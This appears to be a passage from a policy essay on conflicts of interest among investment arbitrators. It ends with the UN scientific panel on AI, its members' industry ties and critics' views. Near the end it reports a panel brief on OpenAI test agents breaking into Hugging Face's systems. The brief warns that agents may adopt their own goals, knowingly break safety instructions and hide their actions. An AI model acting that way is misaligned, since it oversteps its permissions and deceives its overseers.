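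James Kateka kept his seat in the Ukrainian case although he had heard argument about the same events as a judge in Hamburg. There he had ruled only on interim measures, in a published order, whereas the ICC tribunal was about to judge the witnesses' credibility in private. The ICSID case *Caratube v. Kazakhstan* (2014) was a closer precedent for the ICC tribunal. Kazakhstan's appointee, Bruno Boesch, had already sat in another case about many of the same events, and his two colleagues removed him partly because he knew things that they did not.

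### Eiser v. Spain

Buried Hill raised its objection before Sands could influence the tribunal. In *Eiser v. Spain*, the tie came to light only after the award.

Two investors in Spanish solar power claimed compensation after Spain cut the subsidies it had offered. In May 2017 a tribunal unanimously awarded them €128 million. The arbitrator they appointed was Stanimir Alexandrov, and their expert on damages came from the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy. Alexandrov also worked as a lawyer for parties in other arbitrations. He had not told Spain that he and his former law firm had often used Brattle's experts, or that some of that work overlapped with the Spanish case.

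A party that loses at ICSID cannot appeal, but it can ask a new three-member committee to annul the award for certain serious defects, such as an improperly constituted tribunal. In June 2020 a committee annulled the entire *Eiser* award. It applied much the same test as *Blue Bank* and found that an outside observer would see an obvious appearance of bias. By keeping quiet, Alexandrov had also deprived Spain of the chance to challenge him in time.

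The award was unanimous, so the other two votes would have been enough without Alexandrov's, but the committee would not assume that his colleagues had been unaffected by his views. The tribunal in *Croatia v. Slovenia* had been more confident that Jernej Sekolec had not influenced his colleagues, yet it could still restart its deliberations, whereas the *Eiser* committee could only keep the award or annul it.

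The investors lost an award that had taken more than three years to obtain, and the public record shows no wrongdoing by them beyond choosing an arbitrator who failed to disclose a tie. By April 2021 they and Spain were back at ICSID, arguing over another challenge, which failed.

By the end of 2025, tribunals had issued 523 awards under the ICSID Convention, and committees had annulled nine in full and seventeen in part. At least one other full annulment followed from an arbitrator's failure to disclose. In *Rockhopper v. Italy*, a committee annulled the award because the investors' appointee had not disclosed a decades-old criminal conviction in Italy and his later acquittal (Cuatrecasas, 2026). An arbitrator who discloses an old or embarrassing fact at the start might lose one appointment, but omitting it can undo the whole case for the parties.

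### The bar association's lists and the 2023 code

Arbitrators often use the International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest to decide what to disclose. The guidelines, which the association last revised in 2024, set out general principles, including a version of the justifiable doubts test, and sort common situations into coloured lists.

| List | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
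| Red, non-waivable | The person may not serve, even if both sides agree | The arbitrator is a director of one of the parties |
| Red, waivable | The person may serve only if both sides know the facts and expressly agree | The arbitrator has advised one side on the dispute |
| Orange | The arbitrator must disclose the tie, and a party that does not object within 30 days accepts it | One side has appointed the arbitrator at least twice in the past three years |
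| Green | The arbitrator need not disclose anything | The arbitrator has published a general opinion on a legal question in the case |

The 2024 revision added a situation very like Alexandrov's to the orange list. Arbitrators must now disclose if they are working as counsel in another case with an expert who is appearing before them. Having only heard the same expert testify in another case is on the green list, which fits *Buried Hill*, where shared experts alone would not have been enough. The revision also presumes that parties know whatever a reasonable enquiry at the outset would have revealed, so they need to make their own enquiries.

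Alonso's firm was acting against Venezuela and Sands was sitting in a related case, and both situations belong on the orange list too. The list therefore covers all three disputes, but it only calls for the arbitrator to disclose the tie. If a party then objects, somebody still has to judge how serious the tie is.

The guidelines are not binding unless the parties or an institution adopt them. In *Blue Bank*, Kim called them a useful reference but said that the ICSID Convention bound him. The London Court of International Arbitration, which mostly handles commercial disputes, also treats them as soft law, according to CIS Arbitration Forum (2026).

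In July 2023 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators in investment disputes, prepared with ICSID. The code restricts "double-hatting", sitting as arbitrator in one case while acting as counsel or expert witness in another. An arbitrator who reads a treaty clause generously in one case might help a client who relies on the same clause in another.

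Unless the parties agree otherwise, an arbitrator under the code may not work as counsel or expert witness in another case about the same government measures, the same or related parties, or the same provisions of the treaty containing the consent to arbitrate. After the arbitration ends, the ban continues for three years for the same measures or parties and one year for the same treaty provisions. The code applies only where a treaty or the parties adopt it.

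The code's ban on combining roles is quite narrow. Alonso was not himself acting as counsel against Venezuela, and Sands was an arbitrator in both cases. Alexandrov did combine the roles, but the award was annulled because of his link to an expert, which the code covers under a separate duty to disclose professional relationships. A complete ban on double-hatting would be easier to enforce, but it would make it harder for lawyers to start a career as arbitrators, since few can give up their clients after a first appointment.

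### Should colleagues decide?

Critics say that arbitrators are reluctant to remove one another. The pool is small, and HSF Kramer reports that only 8 per cent of appointments in the year to June 2026 went to newcomers. The two who decide may sit with the challenged arbitrator again, or face a similar objection themselves. ICSID's history partly supports the critics. The chair made the first three removals, in 2006 and 2013. Fellow arbitrators first removed a colleague, Boesch, in March 2014.

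Boesch's and Sands's colleagues could also remove them more comfortably than usual, because they only had to say that each man knew too much, not that he was biased or dishonest. They had their own reason to care, since they would have been deciding with less information than their colleague. It may be harder to tell a colleague that he looks too close to the party that appointed him.

But outsiders rarely remove arbitrators either. At the London Court of International Arbitration, the institution's own court decides challenges, and CIS Arbitration Forum reports that two of the 39 filed between 2017 and 2022 succeeded. That is about 5 per cent, close to ICSID's figure, although the London count includes challenges that ended without a ruling. The low rate at ICSID may therefore be due more to the number of weak or tactical challenges parties bring than to who decides them.

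Defenders say that colleagues know the case and can decide quickly. Siqueiros and Goldberg took 50 days from the filing of the challenge, while Kim took 88 after ICSID sent the *Blue Bank* challenges to the newly formed tribunal, partly because the parties asked for more time. Under the current rules, however, colleagues and the chair each have 30 days to decide, and a split between colleagues adds another stage. Knowing the case is also less of an advantage than it sounds, because parties often object soon after an appointment, when nobody on the tribunal knows much, and an outsider can read a list of shared witnesses as easily as a colleague can.

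The chair is not an ideal judge of these challenges either. World Bank presidents are not usually arbitration specialists, and the bank's owners include many of the governments that investors sue. A standing panel of experienced lawyers with no current cases might be both knowledgeable and detached, but ICSID cannot create one simply by changing its rules. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Will Proposed ICSID Arbitration Rule 23 Put an End to Legitimacy Concerns* (2019) pointed out that taking the decision away from an arbitrator's colleagues would require an amendment to the convention. All member states, 158 at the end of 2025, would have to ratify it.

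The 2022 rules partly address this. *Some Highlights of the Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2022) explains that if the unchallenged members cannot decide "for any reason", ICSID treats them as evenly split and the challenge goes to the chair. Arbitrators who feel too close to a colleague can now pass the decision on, but they have to recognize the problem themselves.

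## Whether parties should choose arbitrators at all

Rules on disclosure and challenges let parties keep choosing arbitrators and are meant only to remove the worst choices. In a lecture at the University of Miami on 29 April 2010, Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, argued that a party should no longer choose an arbitrator on its own.

### Paulsson's moral hazard

Paulsson called letting each party appoint an arbitrator a "moral hazard", an insurance term for the temptation to take risks when somebody else bears the loss. A party that appoints a sympathetic arbitrator may win its case while harming its opponent and weakening confidence in arbitration. According to the summary of his lecture in *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (Mourre, 2010), Paulsson argued that parties have no right to appoint an arbitrator on their own, and that nobody can expect a party to accept an award made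 by its opponent's arbitrator. He wanted the two sides jointly, or a neutral body, to choose every arbitrator, preferably from an existing list of qualified people.

Paulsson used the Alaska tribunal of 1903 as an example, and Rogers (2023) repeats his account in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*. President Theodore Roosevelt sent the three American members "personal and confidential" instructions about the result he wanted, and Elihu Root reportedly told Washington what a British member had said to him in private.

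A more recent case shows how pressure can begin before an arbitrator has accepted the job. Loewen, a Canadian company, had brought a claim against the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) over a $500 million court judgment in Mississippi. The arbitrator whom the United States appointed, a former federal judge, later said publicly that officials had told him beforehand, "if we lose this case we could lose NAFTA". The United States won. Nothing shows that the remark affected his vote, but those officials would have had no reason to meet him if a neutral body had made the appointment.

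In *The pernicious institution of the party-appointed arbitrator*, Smit (2010) wanted governments to amend their investment treaties so that a neutral institution would appoint every arbitrator. The Netherlands dropped party appointment from its model investment treaty in 2019. Paulsson took a softer line in a 2013 book. According to Rogers, he asked parties to reconsider the practice and suggested procedures to encourage them to do so.

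### Who writes the dissents

Albert Jan van den Berg, another well-known arbitrator, tried to measure the problem by examining about 150 published awards and decisions by three-member investment tribunals, up to the end of 2008. In 34 of them, or 22 per cent, the losing side's appointee had written a separate opinion. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, stresses that the winning side's appointee had never done so. If both appointees had been equally likely to dissent, the chance of all 34 opinions coming from the losing side's appointee would have been about one in 17 billion. An earlier count by Alan Redfern, which Rogers cites, found the same pattern in 22 dissents from arbitrations at the International Chamber of Commerce in 2001.

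Van den Berg suspected that parties had come to expect a dissent from their appointee whenever they lost. He called on party-appointed arbitrators in investment cases to stop publishing dissents until the arbitration community had dealt with the problem. Withholding dissents would protect the authority of awards but also hide the best public evidence of partiality.

Rogers objected that he had counted every separate opinion as a dissent. In *Wena v. Egypt*, for example, Egypt's appointee agreed with the whole award except the quarterly compounding of interest. Sergio Puig, a law professor who made a similar count, could not tell which side 19 of 54 separate opinions favoured. This is a fair criticism of the 100 per cent figure, but the other 35 opinions all favoured the party that had appointed the writer, so no arbitrator dissented against their own side even under a stricter definition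 of dissent.

The larger difficulty is that most awards have no dissent. If we count every signature without a dissent as a vote for the result, party appointees in van den Berg's sample voted for their own side in roughly 184 of 300 votes, or 61 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for judges ad hoc. But arbitrators may sign awards they disagree with, for example in return for lower damages. Those who hope to preside over tribunals also have a reason not to dissent. In an unpublished 2015 paper that Rogers cites, Anton Strezhnev found that arbitrators who dissented were later appointed to preside less often, though parties did not appoint them less often.

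### The reply by Brower and Rosenberg

Charles Brower and Rosenberg answered both men in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*. They attributed the dissents to an outlook that arbitrators share with the party that appointed them. On this view, the pattern reflects lawyers' careful research into candidates and is not evidence of bad faith. They also pointed out that dissents are far more common in some national courts, such as the US Supreme Court, where 62 per cent of cases had one. Brower later defended judges ad hoc with Massimo Lando.

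Van den Berg replied that the parties to a case do not appoint Supreme Court judges, which defeats the comparison. His other argument, that a shared outlook might explain some of the dissents but not all, is weaker. The winner's appointee would dissent only if the presiding arbitrator and the loser's appointee both supported the winner and the winner's own appointee did not. If each side has picked someone sympathetic, that will almost never happen, even if all three arbitrators are sincere. Careful selection could therefore produce the whole pattern, so the count of dissents cannot show whether arbitrators are also loyal to the party that appointed them.

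Brower and Rosenberg argued mainly that a party would accept defeat more readily from a tribunal it had helped to create, and that no institution can judge how far a party will trust a particular arbitrator. They also warned that the institutions have interests of their own. To get on an official list, a candidate would need good connections with governments or with the institution that keeps the list, and newcomers would find it harder to start.

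Surveys suggest that users want to choose their arbitrators. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, which Rogers cites, 79 per cent of respondents said that appointing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process. Only 7 per cent had a lot of confidence in institutions to make good appointments. But these answers do not show that losing parties comply more willingly when they have helped choose the tribunal. Russia stopped taking part in the arbitration over the Ukrainian ships even though its own appointee was still on the tribunal.

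The surveys also cover only the users. Taxpayers may have to pay when an investor wins, but they had no part in forming the tribunal. Maria Laura Marceddu and Pietro Ortolani tested how people outside the system see it, and concluded that the public would think better of it if permanent judges decided investment disputes. Rogers found two flaws in their experiment. Marceddu and Ortolani had recruited people whom they expected to be critical of investment arbitration, and they described the alternative as a court for human rights disputes, so respondents may have liked it for that reason.

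Brower and Rosenberg also argued that a partisan arbitrator is of little use to a party, because colleagues soon stop listening. This is probably true of crude partisans, but an arbitrator with a milder leaning can still help. Suppose that three arbitrators vote independently and each is equally likely to favour either side. If one party then replaces its appointee with someone who is 70 per cent likely to vote for it, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the other party does the same, the chance returns to 50 per cent, but neither party can safely go back to choosing a neutral person. The arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto has compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

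Rogers defended party appointment on different grounds. Small groups that value agreement tend to overlook obvious objections, so some organizations assign a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging consensus. In her view, a party-appointed arbitrator can do this on a tribunal, a role close to the one Elihu Lauterpacht gave the judge ad hoc. This fits what many appointees do. But unlike an ordinary devil's advocate, who challenges whatever the group is about to decide, an appointee has a reason to object only when the tribunal is turning against the party that chose them. The check therefore works only if both sides have appointees of similar ability.

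### An experiment with practising arbitrators

To separate arbitrators' loyalty from parties' careful selection, Puig and Strezhnev randomly assigned appointments in a worldwide survey of arbitration professionals (*Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, 2017).

*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Puig, 2016) describes an experiment in which 266 participants read a short account of an imaginary dispute. Some learned which party had appointed them, while others had a "blind" appointment and did not. The researchers then asked how the two sides should share the costs of the arbitration. Arbitrators who knew which party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

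Accounts of the comparison group differ slightly. According to Rogers, some participants were told they had been appointed by a neutral method, and others were told nothing about the method. If she is right, the 20 points measure the effect of being appointed by a known party, but not exactly what would happen if tribunals kept that party's identity secret.

Participants were assigned to groups at random, so prior sympathies cannot explain the gap. Puig and Strezhnev call it an affiliation effect, a leaning that comes from the appointment itself. It appeared even though nobody was paying the participants to take a side and no future appointment depended on their answers.

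The size of the effect in real cases is much less certain. Arbitrators often have wide discretion over costs, so a slight sympathy can tip the decision. Sympathy might matter less on a question with a clearer legal answer. Susan Franck, who has run experiments on arbitrators, stressed the difference between answering a survey for 30 or 40 minutes and spending two or three years on a case as a party's appointee. Long exposure to the evidence might weaken the effect, but fees and the hope of another appointment might strengthen it.

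The participants also answered alone. In a real tribunal, the other side's appointee may be just as biased in the opposite direction, and the presiding arbitrator may discount both appointees' views. Puig acknowledged that the experiment could not show how individual biases affect a tribunal's joint decision.

Arbitrators have other sympathies as well. In *The David Effect and ISDS*, a separate paper based on 257 responses, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) asked about costs in an imaginary dispute between an investor and a state. If the state had won, arbitrators were more willing to reimburse its costs when it was poor than when it was rich. In a real case, such a preference could add to the affiliation effect or cancel it.

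### Blind appointment

If arbitrators favor the party that appointed them because they know who it was, an institution could withhold that information. Each side would give the institution a name, and the institution would invite both people without telling them who had chosen whom. The parties would still choose their arbitrators, and the institution would gain little power because its main new duty would be to keep those choices secret.

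Puig's chapter *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* discusses blind appointment as a remedy for affiliation bias and examines its practical difficulties. The parties would have to give up interviewing candidates, which many now do. Arbitrators might also guess who had chosen them. Someone like Santiago Torres Bernárdez, whom only states had appointed, could do so easily. CPR, a dispute resolution institute in New York, already offers a version of the procedure, but Rogers notes that parties generally avoid blind appointment.

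Blind appointment would also not stop a party from choosing someone whose published views suited it, and that person would hold those views whoever had made the appointment. The advantage is greater for a party that knows the candidates better than the other side does. Egan, Matvos and Seru studied consumer arbitration in the United States and found evidence that consumers could do significantly better if both sides had less say in choosing the arbitrator. A reform that addresses this problem has to give at least part of the choice to someone other than the parties.

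### Trade panels and the blocked Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada have each moved part of the choice away from the parties.

| Body | Who chooses the members | If they cannot agree | Nationals of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel | The disputing governments, from names the WTO's staff propose | The WTO's director-general chooses | May not sit unless the parties agree |
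| WTO Appellate Body | All WTO members, by consensus | The seat stays empty | May sit |
| EU–Canada investment tribunal | The EU and Canada jointly, before any dispute | ICSID's secretary-general draws three people from the existing nominations | One from each side, with a presiding member from elsewhere |

A WTO panel decides one trade dispute and normally has three members. WTO staff suggest candidates, and the rules tell governments to oppose them only for "compelling reasons". If the two sides have not agreed on the members within 20 days of the panel's creation, either can ask the director-general to choose, who then has ten days to do so.

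The ban on nationals is broader than ICSID's. It covers citizens of the disputing states and of any state that has formally joined the case as a third party. If the European Union is involved, it covers citizens of every EU country. The largest trading powers join many cases as third parties, so panel members often come from smaller countries. The disputing governments could waive the ban, but each would have to trust the other's nationals.

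The power the parties lose goes mainly to the WTO's staff and its director-general. The staff propose candidates and then help the panel with its legal work. Their influence at both stages is a real concern, but they have less to gain from any one result than a government fighting the case.

A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each appeal, on a rotation that the parties cannot predict. Appellate Body members serve four-year terms, which the WTO's member governments can renew once. This system seems to answer most of Paulsson's objections, since no party chooses who hears its own case.

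But every appointment needs consensus, so any one government can block it. In 2016 the United States refused to support a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disagreed with rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments, complaining among other things that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism, though few supported blocking appointments. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and since then the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals.

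The blockage also weakened the lower panels. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to a body with no members. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members set up a substitute appeal process among themselves, but it binds only governments that join, which the United States has not done.

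Party appointment gives each government influence over its own cases, whereas the Appellate Body's rules gave every government a veto even over cases in which it had no part. A state that refuses to appoint an arbitrator usually cannot stop an arbitration, because someone else makes the appointment. WTO panels have the same protection, and governments could still form them after the Appellate Body had stopped working. Because panels and the Appellate Body belong to the same organization, with the same member governments, this contrast suggests that the lack of a fallback did more harm than the loss of party appointment.

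Appointments to the Appellate Body were political well before the blockage. Manfred Elsig and Mark Pollack, whom Rogers cites, found that candidates had to pass a "gauntlet of ambassadorial interviews" and learned to hide their views on disputed questions. Governments could not choose a judge for a particular case, so they put their effort into choosing the body's members.

### Standing tribunals for investment disputes

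The European Union has tried to replace party-appointed arbitrators in its newer investment agreements. Its agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, provides for a tribunal of fifteen members, with five from EU countries, five from Canada and five from elsewhere. The tribunal's president assigns three members to each case, one from each group, by a rotation that must be random and unpredictable. Members may not work as lawyers or party-appointed experts in other investment disputes. If a party challenges a member, the president of the International Court of Justice decides, so that arbitrators don't have to rule on their colleagues.

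Here Canada and the European Union choose the tribunal's members and the investor has no say, even though every claim is against Canada, the Union or an EU country. Both have some reason to choose fairly, because each also wants protection for its own investors abroad and they choose members before they know which cases will come. Still, an investor might reasonably worry that both would prefer members who are cautious about awarding damages against a state.

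The fallback in the table makes it harder for one government to disable the tribunal by refusing to agree on members, but it works only if there are nominations to draw from. It is still untested, because the tribunal cannot start work until every EU country has ratified the agreement.

The same idea is under negotiation worldwide. Since 2017 a working group of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has discussed how to reform the way investment disputes are settled, and the European Union has pressed for a permanent court. The working group has drafted provisions for a standing tribunal and an appeals body, but as of December 2026 no permanent court is hearing cases. Governments must still agree on a text, ratify it and decide which of their existing investment treaties it should cover.

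A worldwide court would also give each government less power over appointments. A government can usually name one of the three members in the arbitrations it faces today. In a permanent court, Rogers points out, it might have one vote among a hundred or more on who becomes a judge, and larger states would have more to offer in return for votes. South Africa told the working group in 2019 that governments would compete for a few seats and that "political power will play an important role to control the court".

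## The UN scientific panel on AI and its members' interests

The UN General Assembly has asked the forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess AI and report to governments. The panel is an advisory risk assessment body, and several of its members work for companies that build AI systems.

### What the founding resolution requires

The panel's founding text is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, members synthesize and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can also write shorter briefs on particular topics. Neither the reports nor the briefs are binding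 on governments or companies.

Members serve for three years in their personal capacity, so they do not represent a state or an employer. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

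One paragraph of the resolution deals with interests. Candidates must provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. They must do this when nominated and, if appointed, "on an ongoing basis". The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it appoints no one to review them. It has no procedure for a member to step back from a topic or for anyone to seek a member's removal. ICSID arbitrators have a similar duty to disclose, but a party that learns of a tie can challenge the arbitrator.

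The European Union (2025) wrote a more detailed rule for the scientific panel that advises it on AI. Experts must declare any interest that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" their independence, impartiality or objectivity, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The rule covers appearances, much like the justifiable doubts test in arbitration, whereas under the UN resolution candidates judge for themselves which of their interests may affect them.

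The UN text is vague because governments could not agree on anything more precise. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but the governments did not write down how. They left the rules of procedure to the panel, under its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

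### From 2,600 applicants to forty members

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited applications to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI between 25 September and 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed the selection criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders, with "due consideration" for government nominees. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Staff from all three now work in the panel's secretariat, so these bodies helped choose the members and now help them write. WTO staff have a similar double role in trade disputes.

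Because these criteria were so broad and each seat had about 65 applicants, a lot was left to the judgment of the Secretary-General and his officials. The General Assembly then voted on his list as a whole. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The members' terms began on 12 February 2026.

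The United States had asked for the recorded vote. It objected mainly to the panel's existence, calling it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It also complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. It said it would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because the published criteria and total number of applicants do not show why the UN preferred one candidate to another. The concern about ceding authority is harder to understand, because the panel has no authority.

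Ukraine supported the panel but expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists him as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a narrower role than the one Ukraine described, and as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

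Ukraine's complaint was about independence because it concerned Neznamov's job rather than his opinions. Donald McRae and Rüdiger Wolfrum, by contrast, lost their seats over an issue conflict, which concerns opinions. In the arbitration over its ships, Ukraine could have challenged a Russian appointee and obtained a reasoned decision. In the General Assembly, it could only accept all forty names, reject them all or abstain. A separate vote on each name would have let states object to individuals, but it would also have encouraged states to vote down each other's nationals.

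### Nationality and employers

The limit of two members per nationality worked as intended. The forty members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. But several members work for companies based outside their own country.

| Member | Nationality | Company post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
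| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director at Sberbank |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder of Multiverse Computing |

The first four work for American technology companies, and none of them counts towards the American limit. The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university researchers. The limit on affiliations does not help much either, because it applies to each company separately. Two people from each of twenty AI companies could fill the whole panel without breaking the limit. The resolution sets no limit on the total number of members with industry ties.

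Four members out of forty cannot control a report. Oweke still doubted that the panel could be protected from the influence of large technology companies, partly because some had been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The four members have knowledge that the panel needs. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the panel's report.

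Published declarations might matter more for the professors than for the company employees. Readers can look up Barral's employer and take it into account. But companies fund much academic AI research, and a professor may have grants, consulting fees or shares that a short biography leaves out.

Panel members are also unpaid, whereas the United Nations pays judges ad hoc. The members depend on their usual employers for a salary, and in some cases they assess those employers' products.

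### The panel's own rules

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, includes a short section on independence. Members are UN "experts on mission", a status the UN gives to outsiders who do work for it. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The section also refers to general UN regulations on such experts' conduct and accountability.

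A promise not to take instructions deals with only one kind of partiality. It would forbid a Microsoft employee to follow the company's orders about the report, but it would not affect an employee who sincerely shares the company's outlook or worries about a promotion. The declarations of judges ad hoc have the same weakness.

As of December 2026, the panel does not appear to have published any member's declaration of interests, or any rule of its own on when a member must stay out of a discussion, who decides, or how a member could lose a seat. It may have internal procedures, but when the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public.

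The panel has been clearer about its relationship with the United Nations. Its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The United Nations University employs the people who help draft the panel's reports, but they answer to the panel on content.

Governments can also put pressure on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through its terms, which the General Assembly may reconsider during a review of UN digital policy in 2027. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027 as the date of the next annual report, so members will be writing it shortly before governments may decide on the panel's future. Like a judge hoping for a second term, they face a temptation to avoid giving offence.

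### The criticism from Umeå

On 8 July 2026, a week after the panel's preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The critique argues that the panel gave readers no way to check whether it had been captured, but does not accuse it of capture.

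Tucker and colleagues' first complaint was about money and interests. The report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in cash. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names may technically comply, but it does not show whether a donor paid for one meeting or for most of the panel's work. Tucker and colleagues also noted that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests.

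The panel warned that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and that governments mainly see the data developers choose to share. Yet the critics also wrote that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. This criticism is only partly fair, since the report's chart of test scores, for example, uses data from Epoch AI, a research organization that does not build the models.

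The criticism seems stronger for the report's account of hacking. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, traced the report's claims about Mythos, an Anthropic model, to three sources. Two were Anthropic's own pages, and the third was a post by Mozilla, which had taken part in Anthropic's early-access programme for the model. Mozilla had some first-hand knowledge from using the model to find flaws in its own browser, but it was not a detached observer.

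The panel could not easily avoid such sources. Its mandate is to review existing research, and when a company restricts access to a model, the company and its partners may have written most of the research on it. A report can therefore rely on sources with a conflict of interest even if every author is independent, and recusal rules would not prevent this. But the panel could label the claims that nobody outside the company and its partners has tested.

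The third complaint was that the panel had smoothed over disagreement. The panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, yet it presented the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and did not say who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues quoted the panel as saying that no member endorses every point. The actual wording is milder, that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", but their objection stands. The International Court published Julia Sebutinde's votes against every measure and her reasons, whereas the panel's report does not show whether the Google DeepMind and Sberbank members objected to the same paragraph, or to any at all.

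There are reasons to accept this for a first report. The panel had about three months from its first meeting to write it, and in that time held a three-day session in person and more than sixty sessions online. Naming dissenters might also expose members from authoritarian countries to pressure at home, but the panel could have described the competing views without names.

Tucker and colleagues also thought the report gave more space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics. The report does discuss jobs, children, human rights and neglected languages, so the imbalance is a matter of judgment. This kind of partiality is the hardest to remove,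 because almost anyone qualified to serve on the panel has already decided which problems deserve attention.

The critics had their own connections to the panel, most of which they disclosed. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the UN advisory body whose 2024 report recommended creating the panel. All five critics belong to the AI Policy Lab, which receives money from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed grants from the Omidyar Network. The article's disclosure did not mention the lab's February 2025 submission to the United Nations on what the panel's terms of reference should be (AI Policy Lab, 2025). These connections may have made the critics more demanding, but anyone can check their main points against the report and the resolution.

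### The brief on OpenAI and the UN's response

The panel does not appear to have replied directly to the Umeå article. In September it published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), repeated that the UN neither directs the panel's scientific work nor approves its findings. That answers the critics' question about the secretariat, at least formally, but not their questions about members and donors.

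The brief was the panel's first detailed judgment on a named company. It found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. More seriously, it warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Members from Google DeepMind and Meta had interests on both sides, because their employers compete with OpenAI and might welcome criticism of it, but a finding about training methods in general could also apply to their employers' own systems. The panel has published no rule that would have required these members to stay out of the discussion.

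The next day Barral told reporters in New York that she wanted scientists to work out what they know and do not know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). In the press release, Bengio had said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system. The two statements are compatible but differ greatly in emphasis.

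Barral's remark alone does not show whether her caution comes from working for Google. Google would probably prefer calmer headlines, but plenty of scientists with no such tie also dislike alarming language. Bengio has no comparable employer: he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and he has warned about these risks for years. A company that wanted to challenge him would have to rely on issue conflict. If the panel removed everyone with a tie like Barral's or a record like Bengio's, it would lose much of its expertise. If it kept both and printed their disagreement, readers would learn more than they would from a consensus text.

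On 25 September, four days after the brief, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). "Conflicts" here could mean that members had declared interests, as the resolution requires, or that somebody had failed to manage them. A link through a shared donor is more remote than a salary. Published declarations and amounts would have let readers judge how serious the ties were without relying on a journalist to find them.

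### How the climate panel does it

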